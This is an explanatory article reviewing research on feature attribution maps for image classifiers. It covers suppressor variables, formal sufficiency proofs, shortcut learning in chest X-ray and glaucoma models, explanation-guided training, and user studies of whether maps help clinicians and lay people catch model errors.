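For the input (0, −1), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₂, the channel that contains no information about the target. SHAP with conditional filling splits the credit, because *z* could be 1 or −1 when x₁ = 0, and x₂ determines which. For the input (2, 1), SHAP gives x₂ no credit, because x₁ alone shows that *z* is 1. Pattern, a method from the brain-recording paper, measures how each feature varies with the model's output over the whole dataset. It gives x₂ zero because the output equals *z*, which is unrelated to x₂.

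In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues derive such attributions for a more general problem with two features and correlated noise. The gradient, LIME, Integrated Gradients and both versions of SHAP give the suppressor a non-zero attribution, while Pattern and a few other methods that use the correlations in the data give it zero. Their formula for Integrated Gradients contains squared inputs, which can't be right for a linear model. But they are still right that Integrated Gradients gives the suppressor a non-zero attribution, because the correct value, the weight times the distance from the baseline, is non-zero whenever the suppressor differs from its baseline value.

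The effect also appears with more features. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) trained linear classifiers on generated images of 8 by 8 pixels. The class signal was in the upper left and lower left corners, and a disturbance was in the upper left and upper right. The upper right corner therefore had no information about the class, but a classifier could use it to remove the disturbance from the upper left. Layer-wise relevance propagation gave the upper right corner much more importance than the lower left, which had signal and no disturbance. The paper scored each method by how well it ranked informative pixels above uninformative ones, where guessing would score 0.5. LIME levelled off at about 0.6, and Pattern came close to a perfect score when the signal was strong.

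Deletion tests don't expose the problem. If x₂ is set to zero in the example with two channels, the rule returns z + d, which is 0 half the time. Guessing in those cases lowers accuracy from 100 to 75 per cent, so by this test x₂ matters. Retraining without x₂ doesn't expose the problem either, because a classifier that uses x₁ alone can also reach only 75 per cent.

### Error or faithful report?

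Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that an attribution to a suppressor defeats the purposes people use attribution methods for. A doctor who sees an unrelated feature highlighted may reject a good model, or may conclude that the feature is related to the disease. A scientist looking for causes may waste time investigating it. They propose a minimum requirement, called the statistical association property, that a feature should get a non-zero attribution only if it has a statistical association with the target.

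In an example adapted from the 2021 paper, with invented numbers, a blood marker is normally 10 in women and 14 in men, and a disease that is equally common in both raises it by 3. A classifier that subtracts 4 from men's values and diagnoses the disease if the result is above 11.5 is always right. It gives sex a larger weight than the marker, although sex alone doesn't predict the disease.

There are two defensible answers to whether the classifier depends on sex. If an experimenter changes only the recorded sex of a healthy man, the classifier no longer corrects his value of 14 and diagnoses the disease, so in that sense it depends on sex. But a healthy woman would also have had a lower marker, and the classifier would have called her healthy, just as it does the man, so in another sense it does not. *Explainable AI needs formalization* makes the same point about a model equivalent to x₁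 − x₂, where changing the disturbance changes both channels and leaves the output unchanged. The paper uses this to question what it means for a model to "use" a feature.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) defends attributions that describe the model. It doesn't discuss suppressors, but it compares the two ways of filling gaps in SHAP and argues that the right choice depends on the question. For a linear model, SHAP with independent filling gives each feature an attribution equal to its weight times its difference from the average. A feature the model doesn't use has a weight of zero, so its attribution is always zero.

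Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict which borrowers would fail to repay a loan, then replaced up to ten of each applicant's features with average values, starting with those SHAP ranked highest. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from independent filling than when it came from conditional filling. In a second experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a model that tends to use only a few genes from each related group. Conditional filling found more of the 40 because it also gave credit to related genes that the model had left out.

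Conditional filling can cause mistakes by spreading credit across correlated features. In one example, it gave body mass index some importance in a mortality model that did not include it, because body mass index was correlated with features that the model did include.

The loan experiment also shows the limit of explanations that only describe the model. Replacing an applicant's features with averages lowers the predicted risk, but it may not lower the real risk of default. Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses. They object that people want to know something else, and that this varies from person to person. A developer removing unused inputs needs to know which features the model uses, while a regulator needs to know why it uses a protected attribute such as sex.

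So an attribution to x₂ is correct if it means that the model reads this channel, but wrong if it means that the channel tells us about the target. The dispute is over which of these a map should show. The statistical association property is not much help with shortcuts. A hospital's token is a shortcut because it is associated with pneumonia in the training data, so a method with this property may highlight the token as readily as it highlights clouded lung.

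Pattern can't distinguish a shortcut the classifier uses from one it doesn't, either. If signs of disease and the token always occur together, Pattern gives both the same score whichever one the classifier uses, as conditional filling does. This happens because Pattern measures associations in the data, which is also why it scores the suppressor correctly.

Finding out that a feature is a suppressor doesn't make the model safe, because the correction works only while the relation between the features holds. If another hospital's laboratory has already adjusted the blood marker for sex, the classifier will subtract 4 from men's values a second time and miss every sick man.

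### When attributions do settle the question

If the model is linear, attributions are enough to work out its response to any change. A complete and linear method gives each feature

φⱼ = wⱼ · (xⱼ − baseline average of feature j),

and dividing by the distance in brackets gives the weight wⱼ. The division matters. In the example with two channels, Integrated Gradients gave x₂ an attribution of 1 when its value was −1. Reading the positive sign as "a higher x₂ raises the output" would be wrong, because the weight is 1/(−1) = −1. The division is impossible for a feature that equals its baseline average, which needs a different baseline.

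A ReLU network is also linear in any region where none of its units switches between zero and a positive output, so the gradient predicts exactly how the network's output changes within that region. For example, the earlier pneumonia score has zero gradient with respect to the token's brightness when that brightness is 2. This correctly predicts that the score stays the same as the brightness falls to 1, but the prediction fails below 1.

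### Proving that a marker could not matter

A formally sufficient explanation consists of a set of features without scores, and it doesn't require a linear model. A set S is sufficient for a decision if the classifier makes the same decision for every allowed input with the same values for the features in S. If a sufficient set leaves out a hospital's marker, no value of the marker could have changed that decision.

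Suppose a classifier diagnoses pneumonia if at least two of three features are present: clouding, fever and the hospital's marker.

| Patient: clouding, fever, marker | Smallest sufficient sets | Could the marker have changed the decision? | Shapley values with a baseline of (0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | any two of the three | no | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | clouding and marker | yes | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
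| 1, 1, 0 | clouding and fever | no | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

For the patient with all three features, clouding and fever already guarantee the diagnosis, so it would be the same without the marker. The Shapley calculation still gives the marker a third of the credit because it averages over cases where clouding or fever is missing. Clouding and the marker are also a sufficient set for this patient, so finding the marker in one sufficient set doesn't prove it was needed.

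A developer who wants to show that a decision doesn't depend on a marker doesn't have to find the smallest sufficient set of features. Adding features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, so if any sufficient set excludes the marker, the set of all features except the marker is sufficient too. The developer therefore only has to hold the rest of the image fixed and prove that the decision stays the same for every possible value of the marker's pixels, not just the values tried by querying the classifier.

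Trying every value one by one is impossible even for a small marker. If a marker covers 8 by 8 pixels and each can only be black or white, there are 2⁶⁴ possibilities, or about 18 billion billion. A solver can instead calculate limits on the network's score. The earlier pneumonia score shows how:

f = max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₁ − 1) + 0.2·x₂.

The token's brightness x₁ can be anything from 0 to 2, and the clouding x₂ stays at 1. Suppose the classifier reports pneumonia whenever the score is above 0.1. The first term is at least 0 and the second subtracts at most 1, so the score is at least 0 − 1 + 0.2 = −0.8. This limit is too loose to prove that the score stays above 0.1. Splitting the range at a brightness of 1 gives a tighter one. Below 1, the second term is 0, so the score is at least 0.2. Above 1, the first term is at least 1 and the second subtracts at most 1, so the score is again at least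 0.2. The score is therefore always above 0.1, and the token can't change the decision.

Integrated Gradients gave this token 1.0 of the score's 1.2 points. That is also correct, even though the clouding alone is enough for the diagnosis. If the cut-off were 0.5, removing the token would change the decision and the proof would fail.

Each split can double the number of cases. If the marker can switch 50 units in a network on or off, there can be up to 2⁵⁰ cases, or about 10¹⁵. Solvers can often rule out many cases together, so the difficulty depends on the size of the network, how many units the marker affects, and how tight the limits are. But because a ReLU network can represent any logical formula, no known method avoids this growth in the worst case, and a solver may run out of time without settling the question.

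A successful proof applies only to one image and the pixels and values the developer allowed to vary. It doesn't cover the same marker in another corner, and the features held fixed may contain other shortcuts, such as the sharpness of the whole X-ray. A proof for one patient also can't rule out that the marker affects other patients' diagnoses. In the table, the marker could not have changed the decision for two patients, but it decided the third patient's diagnosis.

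## Does a sensible-looking map mean a sound reason?

Hospitals are more likely to get an attribution map with each prediction than a formal proof about the classifier's decisions. The hope is that a reader will notice when the classifier relies on the wrong part of the image. If that hope is justified, maps of wrong decisions should look less sensible than maps of right ones, and training a model to produce sensible maps should make it rely less on shortcuts. Researchers have tested both expectations, with mostly discouraging results.

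### Can a map reveal a wrong decision?

Chapagai and colleagues trained two models on chest X-rays from one American hospital, the NIH Clinical Center. One was a convolutional network and the other a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a grid of patches. They tested both on X-rays from the same hospital, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each X-ray, each model made a decision on 12 findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, which gave 303,768 decisions per model. When a model flagged a finding, it was wrong 47 to 66 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the site.

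To measure how sensible a map looked, they calculated its enrichment:

E = (share of the attribution inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers).

If the chest covers 60 per cent of the image and contains 90 per cent of the attribution, E is 1.5. If the attribution is spread evenly over the image, E is 1. Hospitals frame the chest differently, so dividing by the chest's share of the image makes their maps comparable.

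At the training hospital, enrichment was about as good as guessing at separating right flags from wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.484 for the convolutional network and 0.524 for the transformer, and guessing gives 0.5. The model's decision margin (the distance between its score and the cut-off for flagging) did better, with AUROCs of 0.646 and 0.660.

This is probably because a confident false alarm also requires strong evidence for the finding, and on a chest X-ray that evidence is usually in the chest whether or not the patient has the disease. For the convolutional network, the map only rearranges the evidence behind the score.

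A weak signal could still add something to a stronger one. Chapagai and colleagues fitted a formula that predicted errors from the margin and from how much the model's output changed when they mirrored the X-ray, then added enrichment to it. The largest estimated gain for flags was 0.005, and the confidence intervals exclude a gain above 0.011 for either model at any site.

In Hanoi, adding enrichment to the formula lowered the convolutional network's AUROC by 0.023. The formula gave enrichment a negative weight because, at the training hospital, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong after accounting for confidence. In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were more often right, and enrichment alone had an AUROC of 0.618, so the formula penalised the wrong flags less than it should have relative to the right ones. Refitting the formula with labels from Hanoi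 made the weight positive but still did not clearly improve the detection of wrong flags.

Much of the reversal probably comes from the mix of findings. If a model is usually right when it flags an enlarged heart, and its maps for those flags are concentrated, enrichment will seem to predict correctness wherever the model flags many enlarged hearts, even if it can't separate right from wrong flags for that finding. When Chapagai and colleagues compared flags for the same finding at the same site, enrichment predicted correctness better than guessing in only 3 of 20 comparisons for the convolutional network and in none of 23 for the transformer.

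For findings that the convolutional network did not flag, a sensible map was a bad sign. The maps were more concentrated on the chest when the network had missed a real finding than when there was nothing to find. Chapagai and colleagues interpret these cases as near misses, in which the network had strong evidence that fell just short of the cut-off. The margin already reflects how close a case was to the cut-off, but with labelled cases from Stanford, adding enrichment still improved the detection of missed findings, by 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer. This is the best result for maps in the study, but to benefit from it, a hospital would need its own labelled cases and readers who treat a sensible map as a warning.

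### Is the chest too large a target?

A map can fall inside the chest and still miss the diseased part of it. In *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) used a finer standard, the boxes that radiologists had drawn around each finding. They made Integrated Gradients maps for three models on X-rays from the Hanoi collection. When a model reported the wrong finding, its map still tended to highlight a real abnormality, more than chance would predict. For one transformer, they classed the map as attentive to the finding in 51.4 per cent of the findings it missed, including every missed enlarged heart. Using a smaller target therefore doesn't remove the problem. However, these results come from a single collection, and one of the three models marginally failed a randomisation test.

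A wrong answer also doesn't imply a wrong reason. A radiologist can study the right patch of lung and mistake a scar for a tumour, and a classifier may do something similar. Some of the apparent false alarms at the training hospital may have been correct, because the software that extracted the labels there from written reports made errors. So while these studies show that a sensible map is no reason to trust the particular diagnosis beside it, they don't measure how well maps detect shortcuts.

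### Training for sensible maps

A developer can also make sensible maps part of the training. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed this with a loss function, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

loss = Σ −log(probability of the correct label) + λ₁ Σ (A × g)² + λ₂ Σ θ².

The first term penalises wrong answers. In the second, A is 1 for pixels that a person has marked as irrelevant and 0 for all others, and *g* is the gradient of the sum of the log class probabilities with respect to each pixel. This term is large when a small change to an irrelevant pixel would change the output. The third term keeps the network's weights θ small, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the second and third terms. Ross and colleagues chose not to reward large gradients on relevant pixels, because a confident model can reasonably have small gradients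 there.

One test of the method used images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network correctly classified 99.6 per cent of the training images but only 55 per cent of the test images. With the penalty applied to the squares, test accuracy rose to about 96 per cent, the level the same network reached when trained and tested on digits without squares.

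Ross and colleagues also proposed a version for when nobody knows which pixels are irrelevant. It trains a network, marks the pixels with the largest gradients as irrelevant, and trains another network that has to find a different rule. An expert then chooses among the networks. On the digits, one repetition was enough to produce a network that didn't rely on the squares.

They argued that if explanations faithfully describe a model, then forcing the explanations to match expert knowledge should also bring the model closer to that knowledge. The condition seems to hold for the digits, but later experiments suggest that it often fails.

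### Better maps without better models

*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tested several such methods on chest X-rays. In one task, 90 per cent of the training patients with enlarged hearts came from a Spanish collection and 10 per cent from an American one, and the test patients had the opposite pattern. The other task linked pneumonia to the direction of the X-ray beam instead. A model that relied on the hospital or the beam direction would therefore do badly in the test.

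The table shows five of the six training methods. Overlap is the area shared by the highlighted and expected regions, divided by the area the two cover together. The expected region was a central circle for enlarged hearts and boxes drawn by radiologists for pneumonia.

| Training method | Enlarged heart: AUROC | Enlarged heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUROC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
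| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask, a gradient penalty on the difference between the two class scores | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff, which penalises internal activations that change when the surroundings are scrambled | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Training on images with scrambled surroundings | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

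For enlarged hearts, GradMask and ActDiff improved both the maps and the accuracy, but training with scrambled surroundings, which had the highest average AUROC, slightly reduced the overlap. For pneumonia, choosing the model with the best maps would have meant choosing GradMask's, which did no better than guessing. ActDiff produced the best pneumonia model, though its maps were slightly worse than those from ordinary training.

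In a simpler task, counting crosses in artificial pictures with a misleading box in one corner, better maps and better accuracy did go together. Like the box, the grey squares in the digits were small and separate from the object, which may help explain why the gradient penalty worked so well there. An exception in the counting task was a model trained with scrambled surroundings, which had never seen the misleading box intact. It did well in the test, but its maps still highlighted the box.

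Viviano and colleagues doubted whether attribution maps could diagnose this kind of failure. They pointed out that their datasets were small and the differences between training and test images extreme, so the link between maps and accuracy could be stronger elsewhere.

Dembinsky and colleagues' clothing pictures allow a cleaner test, because the researchers planted the shortcuts and knew exactly where the object was. Two of their training penalties acted on the gradient map. One penalized the share of attribution outside the object, and the other a poor match between the map and the object's outline. These penalties improved the maps far more than they improved accuracy on pictures with scrambled shortcuts, which rose by at most 1.6 points. That gain may be overstated, because the researchers reported each penalty at the strength that gave the best accuracy on those pictures.

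The penalties clearly improved gradient maps and the closely related SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients maps, but maps from LIME, SHAP and occlusion, which measure what happens when parts of the image are hidden, improved less, and not as consistently. If the models had shifted their reliance to the object, those maps should have shifted as well. Dembinsky and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

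In one setting, a coloured square matched the class in 95 per cent of the training pictures, and the researchers combined the map penalties with training on altered images. The model became more accurate when the squares were scrambled and relied more on the object. The maps also moved towards the object, but their faithfulness scores fell. According to Dembinsky and colleagues, training moved the maps further towards the object than it moved the model, so the maps understated how much the model still used the square.

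### Why the decision rule can stay the same

A gradient penalty acts on the slope of the model's output at the training images, but a shortcut's effect depends on what happens between them. Let *t* be the brightness of a hospital's token, which is 0 in training images without the token and 1 in images with it. Suppose the token contributes this amount to a pneumonia score:

s(t) = 2·max(0, t − 0.25) − 2·max(0, t − 0.75).

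The function is flat up to 0.25, rises to 1 at 0.75 and is flat after that. Its slope is zero at both 0 and 1, so a penalty on the token's gradient is zero for every training image. But adding the token still raises the score by 1, so training can reduce the penalty to zero without weakening the shortcut.

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for a family of smooth functions. Even if the slope for an irrelevant feature is zero at every training point, the output can still change with that feature unless the function is very smooth overall. A strong penalty on the size of the weights can provide that smoothness, but it also smooths the response to relevant features, which can make the model less accurate.

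A model can also reduce a penalty on the share of attribution outside the object by responding more strongly to the object, even if it responds to the shortcut exactly as before. If the gradients inside and outside the object each add up to 1, half the attribution is outside. Increasing the inside total to 4 while the outside total stays at 1 reduces the outside share to 20 per cent.

Heo and colleagues instead changed the irrelevant pixels during training and penalised the model for getting the altered images wrong. This targets the model's behaviour directly, but works less well when many pixels are irrelevant. In their simplified example, one proper feature equals the target plus noise, and D irrelevant features match the target exactly in the training data. Training with random changes to the irrelevant features gives the proper feature a weight of K/(K + D), where K is larger when there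 is less noise. With K = 10, the weight is 0.91 for one irrelevant feature but only 0.1 for 90 of them. Combining these changes with a gradient penalty worked best and cut error rates by 20 to 90 per cent compared with the best earlier method.

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) keeps the gradient penalty but applies it to the largest gradient found near each training image. In the token example, searching within 0.1 of each image would find only slopes of zero, but searching within 0.3 would find the slope of 2. If the slope stays below some small number δ all the way from *t* = 0 to *t* = 1, adding the token can't raise the score by more than δ. A penalty that searches widely enough therefore constrains the decision rule.

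Ghitu and colleagues report about 20 per cent fewer errors than earlier methods, and found that marking the irrelevant pixels in only a fifth of the training images could be enough. Finding the exact largest gradient is too slow for a large network, so they approximated it. Dembinsky and colleagues did not test this method, so their low figure of 1.6 points is not evidence against it. Explanation-guided training can work, but the evidence that it has worked is accuracy on images where the shortcut fails. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) presents a newer method with similar caution, describing its result as agreement between attributions and human expectations, not as proof that the model will be reliable in use.

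All of these developers wanted honest maps, but people can also make maps misleading on purpose.

### The right place, the wrong property

A map can be faithful and highlight the right place while the model uses the wrong property of that place. Glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, provides an example. In a photograph of the back of the eye, the nerve appears as a round optic disc with a paler cup at its centre. Doctors check for glaucoma by looking at the size of the cup relative to the disc. The size of the disc alone is not a sign of the disease.

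Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, trained networks on a collection of 1,345 such photographs, with different parts hidden. They tested each network on photographs with the same parts hidden.

| What the network could see | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.68 |
| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except a box around the disc | 0.44 |

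These results look reassuring because the networks performed best with the disc alone and close to chance without it. A SHAP map for one of the photographs also highlighted the disc, along with the edges of the eye.

The researchers then enlarged the visible area around the disc in the photographs of only one class. At every enlargement, the network trained on discs alone ranked every eye with glaucoma above every healthy eye, an AUROC of 1.0. The enlargement had added no information about the relative size of the cup, so the network was apparently using the size of the visible disc.

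In an invented example, one patient has a disc 2 millimetres wide with a cup of 1 millimetre, a cup-to-disc ratio of 0.5. Another has a disc of 1.5 millimetres with a cup of 1.05, a ratio of 0.7. A model that uses the ratio would rate the second patient as more likely to have glaucoma, while a model that uses disc size would rate the first as more likely. Maps from both models could still highlight the disc in both patients.

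Completeness doesn't help distinguish the two models. If a model responds to nothing outside the disc, a method such as SHAP or Integrated Gradients must attribute the whole difference in score from the baseline to the disc, whichever property the model uses. A very detailed map might distinguish them by showing whether the edge of the cup matters, but Sourget and colleagues made their SHAP maps from larger patches.

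The size test used a network trained on discs cut out of their surroundings, where the size of the cut-out is unusually easy to see. A network trained on whole photographs may not have learned the same rule, though Sourget and colleagues say it could have. If it did, it would probably do worse for groups of people whose discs are unusually large or small.

The same paper found a more visible version of the problem in chest X-rays. For enlarged hearts, SHAP highlighted the heart but also pacemakers, which are more common in patients with the condition but don't cause it. A pacemaker usually appears within the outline of the chest, so attribution to it would score as sensible on a measure such as enrichment. A radiologist could at least recognise the pacemaker in the map and question it.

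Hiding parts of the image was also a better test for shortcuts on the chest X-rays than on the eye photographs. Networks trained on X-rays with a box around the lungs blanked out still reached an AUROC of at least 0.74 for each of five findings. A radiology resident identified only 2 of 35 findings in images with the lungs hidden, so the networks were probably using cues that doctors do not. In the eye photographs, hiding the disc revealed nothing suspicious, because the suspected shortcut was the size of the disc itself. To test for this shortcut in a network trained on whole photographs, an experimenter could enlarge the disc and the cup together, keeping their ratio the same, and see whether the diagnosis changes.

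## What do people conclude from a map?

A doctor who sees a map highlight the optic disc will probably assume that the network relies on the cup inside it, as she would, rather than on the size of the disc. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) describe this mistake in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. The brightest patch of a pneumonia map may contain clouded lung, the border of the heart and a texture from the X-ray machine. The map doesn't show which of these the model used, and clinicians tend to assume it was the one they would have found important.

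A reader who expects the lungs to matter also looks for the cause of a highlight on the shoulder, because it surprises her, but accepts a highlight on the lung without investigating further. This is confirmation bias, the habit of accepting evidence that fits an expectation without testing it.

Researchers can make the same mistake about attribution methods. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes a person who sees a map that highlights an object, concludes that the network uses the object, and so counts the method as correct, although the network may use other features. This reasoning is circular, because she approves the model based on the map and then uses her belief about the model to approve the map.

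Researchers have asked people to approve a model, diagnose patients with its help, predict its output and catch its mistakes. Maps were more useful for some of these tasks than for others.

### Would they deploy the model?

The experiments with the hospital tag, the stripe and the blur included a study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Adebayo and colleagues asked them to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They told one randomly chosen group about the possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing. Participants saw the model's predictions alone or with one of three explanations: SmoothGrad maps, scores for how strongly a class depends on named concepts, or the training images that had most influenced a prediction. These are the median ratings:

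| What participants saw | Normal model: no hint, hint | Shortcut model: no hint, hint |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4, 3 | 4, 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Concept scores | 4, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Influential training images | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

When participants had no hint, all three explanations lowered the rating of the shortcut models from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Participants therefore hesitated but did not reject the models. The training images lowered the rating of the normal models just as much, which suggests that these images made people more cautious in general.

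When participants were given a hint, only the concept scores led them to reject the shortcut models. This is probably because the method scores the suspected cue separately, so a person who knows about the tag can look up its score. With a map, she has to judge whether the tag is bright enough to matter.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations were ineffective for people who did not know about the shortcut. But with or without a hint, participants who saw maps gave the normal models a median rating one point higher than the shortcut models, while those who saw only predictions did not. The maps may therefore have given participants some information about the shortcut, though a median on a five-point scale can move a point when a few people change their answers. A rating of 3 would still be little help to a developer who has to decide about one model.

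### Clinicians and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial in which the maps were meant to look wrong. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They reviewed online descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

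The clinicians assessed the first two cases without a model, and their baseline accuracy was 73.0 per cent. The next six cases came with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. One biased model, for example, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The study randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heatmap with each prediction and 231 to see no heatmap.

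| What clinicians saw | Change from baseline, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Showing clinicians heatmaps raised their accuracy with the biased model by 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The true effect could therefore be slightly harmful, zero, or large enough to undo nearly two-thirds of the accuracy loss the model caused. Even at the top of that range, clinicians would have been more accurate with no model at all.

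The estimated gains from the heatmaps were similar for the biased model (2.3 points) and the standard one (1.5 points). If the heatmaps had worked as a warning, they should have helped much more with the biased model. Sarah Jabbour, the first author, told The Hospitalist that the team had made the explanations obvious, with the model "completely focused" on areas unrelated to the condition, and had expected clinicians to notice. Most of the harm came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient did not have.

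This failure differs from the one with the optic disc because the maps did not match what a clinician would expect to see. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a heatmap that highlighted areas of low bone density in patients over 80. To recognise the fault, a clinician had to notice that the highlight was on bone, realise that low bone density is a sign of age, and infer that the model was using age in place of signs of pneumonia. A clinician who missed this could still find her own reason to agree with the diagnosis in the patient's symptoms and laboratory results.

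The trial has limits. Its participants were younger than average and answered a web survey without a patient in front of them. They also make treatment decisions, and clinicians more familiar with such explanations might have understood them better.

Maps also added little in a smaller study of specialists. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans without a model, then with its predictions, and then with predictions and SmoothGrad maps. Their accuracy was 82.5, 87.7 and 88.5 per cent. The gain from adding maps was not statistically significant, and some of it could be due to practice, since the maps always came last.

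### Can people predict what the model will do?

The best results for maps come from studies that asked people about the model itself. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) argue in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that a person who understands a model's rule should be able to predict its output on new images. Liking an explanation does not count under this test, because a participant who likes it but has misunderstood the model will predict badly.

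Their participants studied five images with the model's prediction and an attribution map for each. They then predicted the model's output on seven new images without maps, and repeated this twice more with other images. Hiding the maps during the test meant that nobody could simply read the prediction off the map. Other participants did the same without maps, or with a map computed from the image alone, which had no connection to the model. The score for usefulness is

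accuracy of people who studied with maps / accuracy of people who studied without them,

combined over the three rounds. A score above 1 means that the maps helped.

The researchers recruited 1,150 people online and used three tasks, with about 30 people for each kind of map. In the first task, a network told huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, a network sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't separate by overall shape. In the third, a standard ImageNet classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes. For the animal images, half of the predictions participants saw were wrong, so knowing the right answer did not help them guess the model's prediction.

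| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The gain was large for huskies and wolves. After the last round of study, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1 per cent of the outputs correctly, compared with 62.9 per cent for people who had seen none. This supports the earlier study by Ribeiro and colleagues with a stricter measure, because it tests what participants could do rather than whether they said they trusted the model. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave smaller but still significant gains on the leaves. No method helped on the foxes, where Grad-CAM, which had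 scored best on huskies and wolves, scored worst.

Colin and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure on foxes and found that it fit with how alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. In the husky and wolf images, snow and grass look different, so a person who learns that the background matters can work out the rest. The two kinds of fox have similar ears, so learning that the ear matters doesn't reveal whether the network responds to its length, shape or colour. Deletion scores did not explain the failure, and some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful by that measure. Simpler maps were more useful for huskies and wolves, but simplicity did not explain the failure on foxes either.

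Three tasks provide limited evidence for such a correlation, and they also differed in other ways. But the explanation fits the glaucoma example, where a map could show the right place without showing which property the classifier used there. It also suggests that readers will have to supply the reason themselves whenever the proper evidence and the shortcut are in the same place.

### Accepting or rejecting a label

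The more practical question for people who work with a classifier is usually whether to accept its answer. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) studied this with 320 members of the public in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*. Each participant saw a photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a map, made with Grad-CAM or with a method that searches for the pixels that best support the label. Others saw a heatmap from a separate program that marks whatever object stands out, without using the classifier. Another group saw the three most similar training images with the same label.

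On ordinary ImageNet photographs, maps seemed to help. An automatic rule that accepted labels above a fixed confidence was right 80.79 per cent of the time. People who saw only the confidence reached 84.79 per cent, and people with heatmaps reached up to 88.77 per cent. But people with heatmaps from the separate program also beat the automatic rule by at least 6 points. Those heatmaps contain no information about the classifier's reasons, so the benefit may come from pointing people to the object rather than from teaching them about the model.

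People's overall accuracy can also rise while they catch fewer of the classifier's mistakes. In an invented example, a classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly. Without maps, a reader accepts 80 of the correct labels and rejects 6 of the 10 wrong ones, so she makes 86 correct decisions. With maps, she becomes more trusting, accepts 87 of the correct labels and rejects only 3 of the wrong ones. She now makes 90 correct decisions but lets through 7 errors instead of 4.

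Nguyen and colleagues found that people who saw explanations generally accepted more labels, except for those who saw the heatmaps from the separate program. They also compared the groups on a mixture in which two-thirds of the labels were wrong, with half of the wrong labels coming from adversarial images. On this mixture, Grad-CAM users were right 72.58 per cent of the time and people who saw only the confidence were right 72.44 per cent of the time, so the maps no longer gave an advantage.

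Explanations gave false reassurance most clearly in a test with pictures of 120 dog breeds, which most people can't tell apart. When adversarial changes made the classifier name the wrong breed, people who saw only its confidence caught the most errors. Adding any explanation tended to make people agree with the wrong label. The maps usually highlighted a broad part of the dog's body, where people would expect to find evidence of its breed.

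The similar training images worked better than maps on ImageNet, where people made 76.08 per cent of decisions correctly on the mixture. When the classifier labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, for example, three pictures of lorikeets showed a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater did not have. This helped people judge the label but did not explain why the classifier had assigned it. For dog breeds, the same kind of pictures lowered accuracy on the mixture from 61.71 to 57.20 per cent, because the wrong breed often looked almost identical to the right one.

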